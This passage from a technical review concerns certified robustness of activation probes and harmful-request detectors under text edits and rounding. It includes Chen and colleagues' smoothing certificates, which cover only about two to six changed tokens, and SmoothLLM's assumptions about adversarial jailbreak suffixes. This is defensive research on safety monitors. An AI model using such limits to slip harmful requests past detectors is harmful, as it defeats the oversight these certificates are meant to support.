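The norm can also be a poor predictor of which decisions will change. Koomullil used 70% of the rewordings of each question to set a distance limit, then tried to predict which of the remaining 30% would change the top ten search results. The predictions had an F1 score of 0.13 out of 1 (F1 combines precision and recall). Ranking many documents is more fragile than comparing one score with a threshold, but the result is still a reason to test the method by counting actual flips on fresh data. If an operator found no flips in 1,000 independent tests, the true flip rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence.

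Khatri's study tested 768 linear and nonlinear probes for film-review sentiment and spam under different batch sizes and number formats. When the probes read the prompt, which was identical across runs, 0.076% of decisions changed. When they read the twentieth token of the model's reply, 2.76% changed. Accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because gains and losses mostly cancelled, which is why it is important to count individual flips. Most of the flips on replies occurred where rounding had led the model to choose different words. Among those replies, 12.9% of decisions changed, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched. A small ε may therefore cover the effect of rounding on fixed text but not the different text that rounding can produce.

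### Certificates that start from the text

No published work appears to certify a trained activation probe from input text to output score. The closest results cover a finite list of texts, random edits, or a detector that votes over noisy copies of the text.

Koomullil's certificate covers a finite, declared set of rewordings. It finds the largest distance between the original text's embedding and the embedding of any rewording. The similarity between a text and a stored document is a linear score, so this distance limits how much the similarity can change. Lean checks the calculation. The proof is valid for every text in the set, but we could get an exact answer by computing each text's score directly.

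The same approach can certify a probe if the list contains every permitted edit. A message of 500 letters with about five neighbouring keys per letter has about 2,500 versions with one typing error, which is few enough to run through the model. With two errors, there are about 3.1 million. This brute-force certificate doesn't require a norm, but it holds only for the tested message and, because of rounding, the tested hardware and software settings.

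Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify against random edits. They point out that such edits can shift a model's output in a consistent direction, so the average output for edited prompts differs from the original output. Their certificate requires the margin to exceed this average shift plus an allowance for random variation. For example, by Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity falls more than 3.2 standard deviations from its mean at most 10% of the time, whatever its distribution.

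They tested this on classification tasks in which the model's first word is its answer. With two possible answers, the margin is the difference between two output scores, so it is a linear probe on the model's final normalised activation, though its weights come from the model itself. The table shows the average share of examples for which they could certify that at most 10% of random edits would change a correct answer. "Corrected" means after subtracting a linear prediction of the shift, which in effect replaces the probe with another linear probe.

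| Model | Format changes | Format changes, corrected | Text changes | Text changes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

The correction reduced average accuracy on unedited prompts by 1% to 16%, depending on the model and the type of edit. The guarantee also assumes that the edits are random and that their average effect and variability are known. An operator could apply the same method to a trained probe's score under the same assumptions.

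Smoothing over text edits can also cover deliberate changes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models that detect harmful requests. The detector reads many copies of a request, each with random tokens masked or replaced, and raises an alarm if its average output exceeds a threshold. With GPT-4o as the detector and random replacement, the certificate covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the request. With Llama 3 8B as the detector, it covered an average of 6.41 tokens added at the end.

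These guarantees require a very low alarm threshold. Suppose each token is masked with probability β, and d tokens differ between the original and the altered request. The two requests become identical when all d tokens are masked, which happens with probability βᵈ. So even if the detector flags every masked copy of the original, it is only guaranteed to flag at least a share βᵈ of the altered copies. For two changed tokens and β = 0.1, that is 1%. For six added tokens and β = 0.25, it is about 0.02%. A threshold this low is practical only if the detector almost never flags masked copies of ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues report no false alarms on several sets of normal requests.

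Better mathematics could not extend the guarantee far on these requests, because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues estimate that even a human judge could have an average radius of only 2.12 tokens on the same data. Their method would work with an activation probe as the detector. The guarantee would then cover the whole path from text to decision but, as with any smoothing certificate, would apply to the vote rather than to the original probe.

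Some text-level certificates also depend on assumptions about the attack. The certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt, relies on the assumption that an adversarial suffix always fails once at least k of its characters are changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change. For one attack on Llama 2, their fitted curve still gives a success rate of about 4% after six changes. They use a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with at least a stated probability, which they estimate from known attacks. This makes the certificate more realistic, but an attack that tolerates more changes than the tested ones could still invalidate it.
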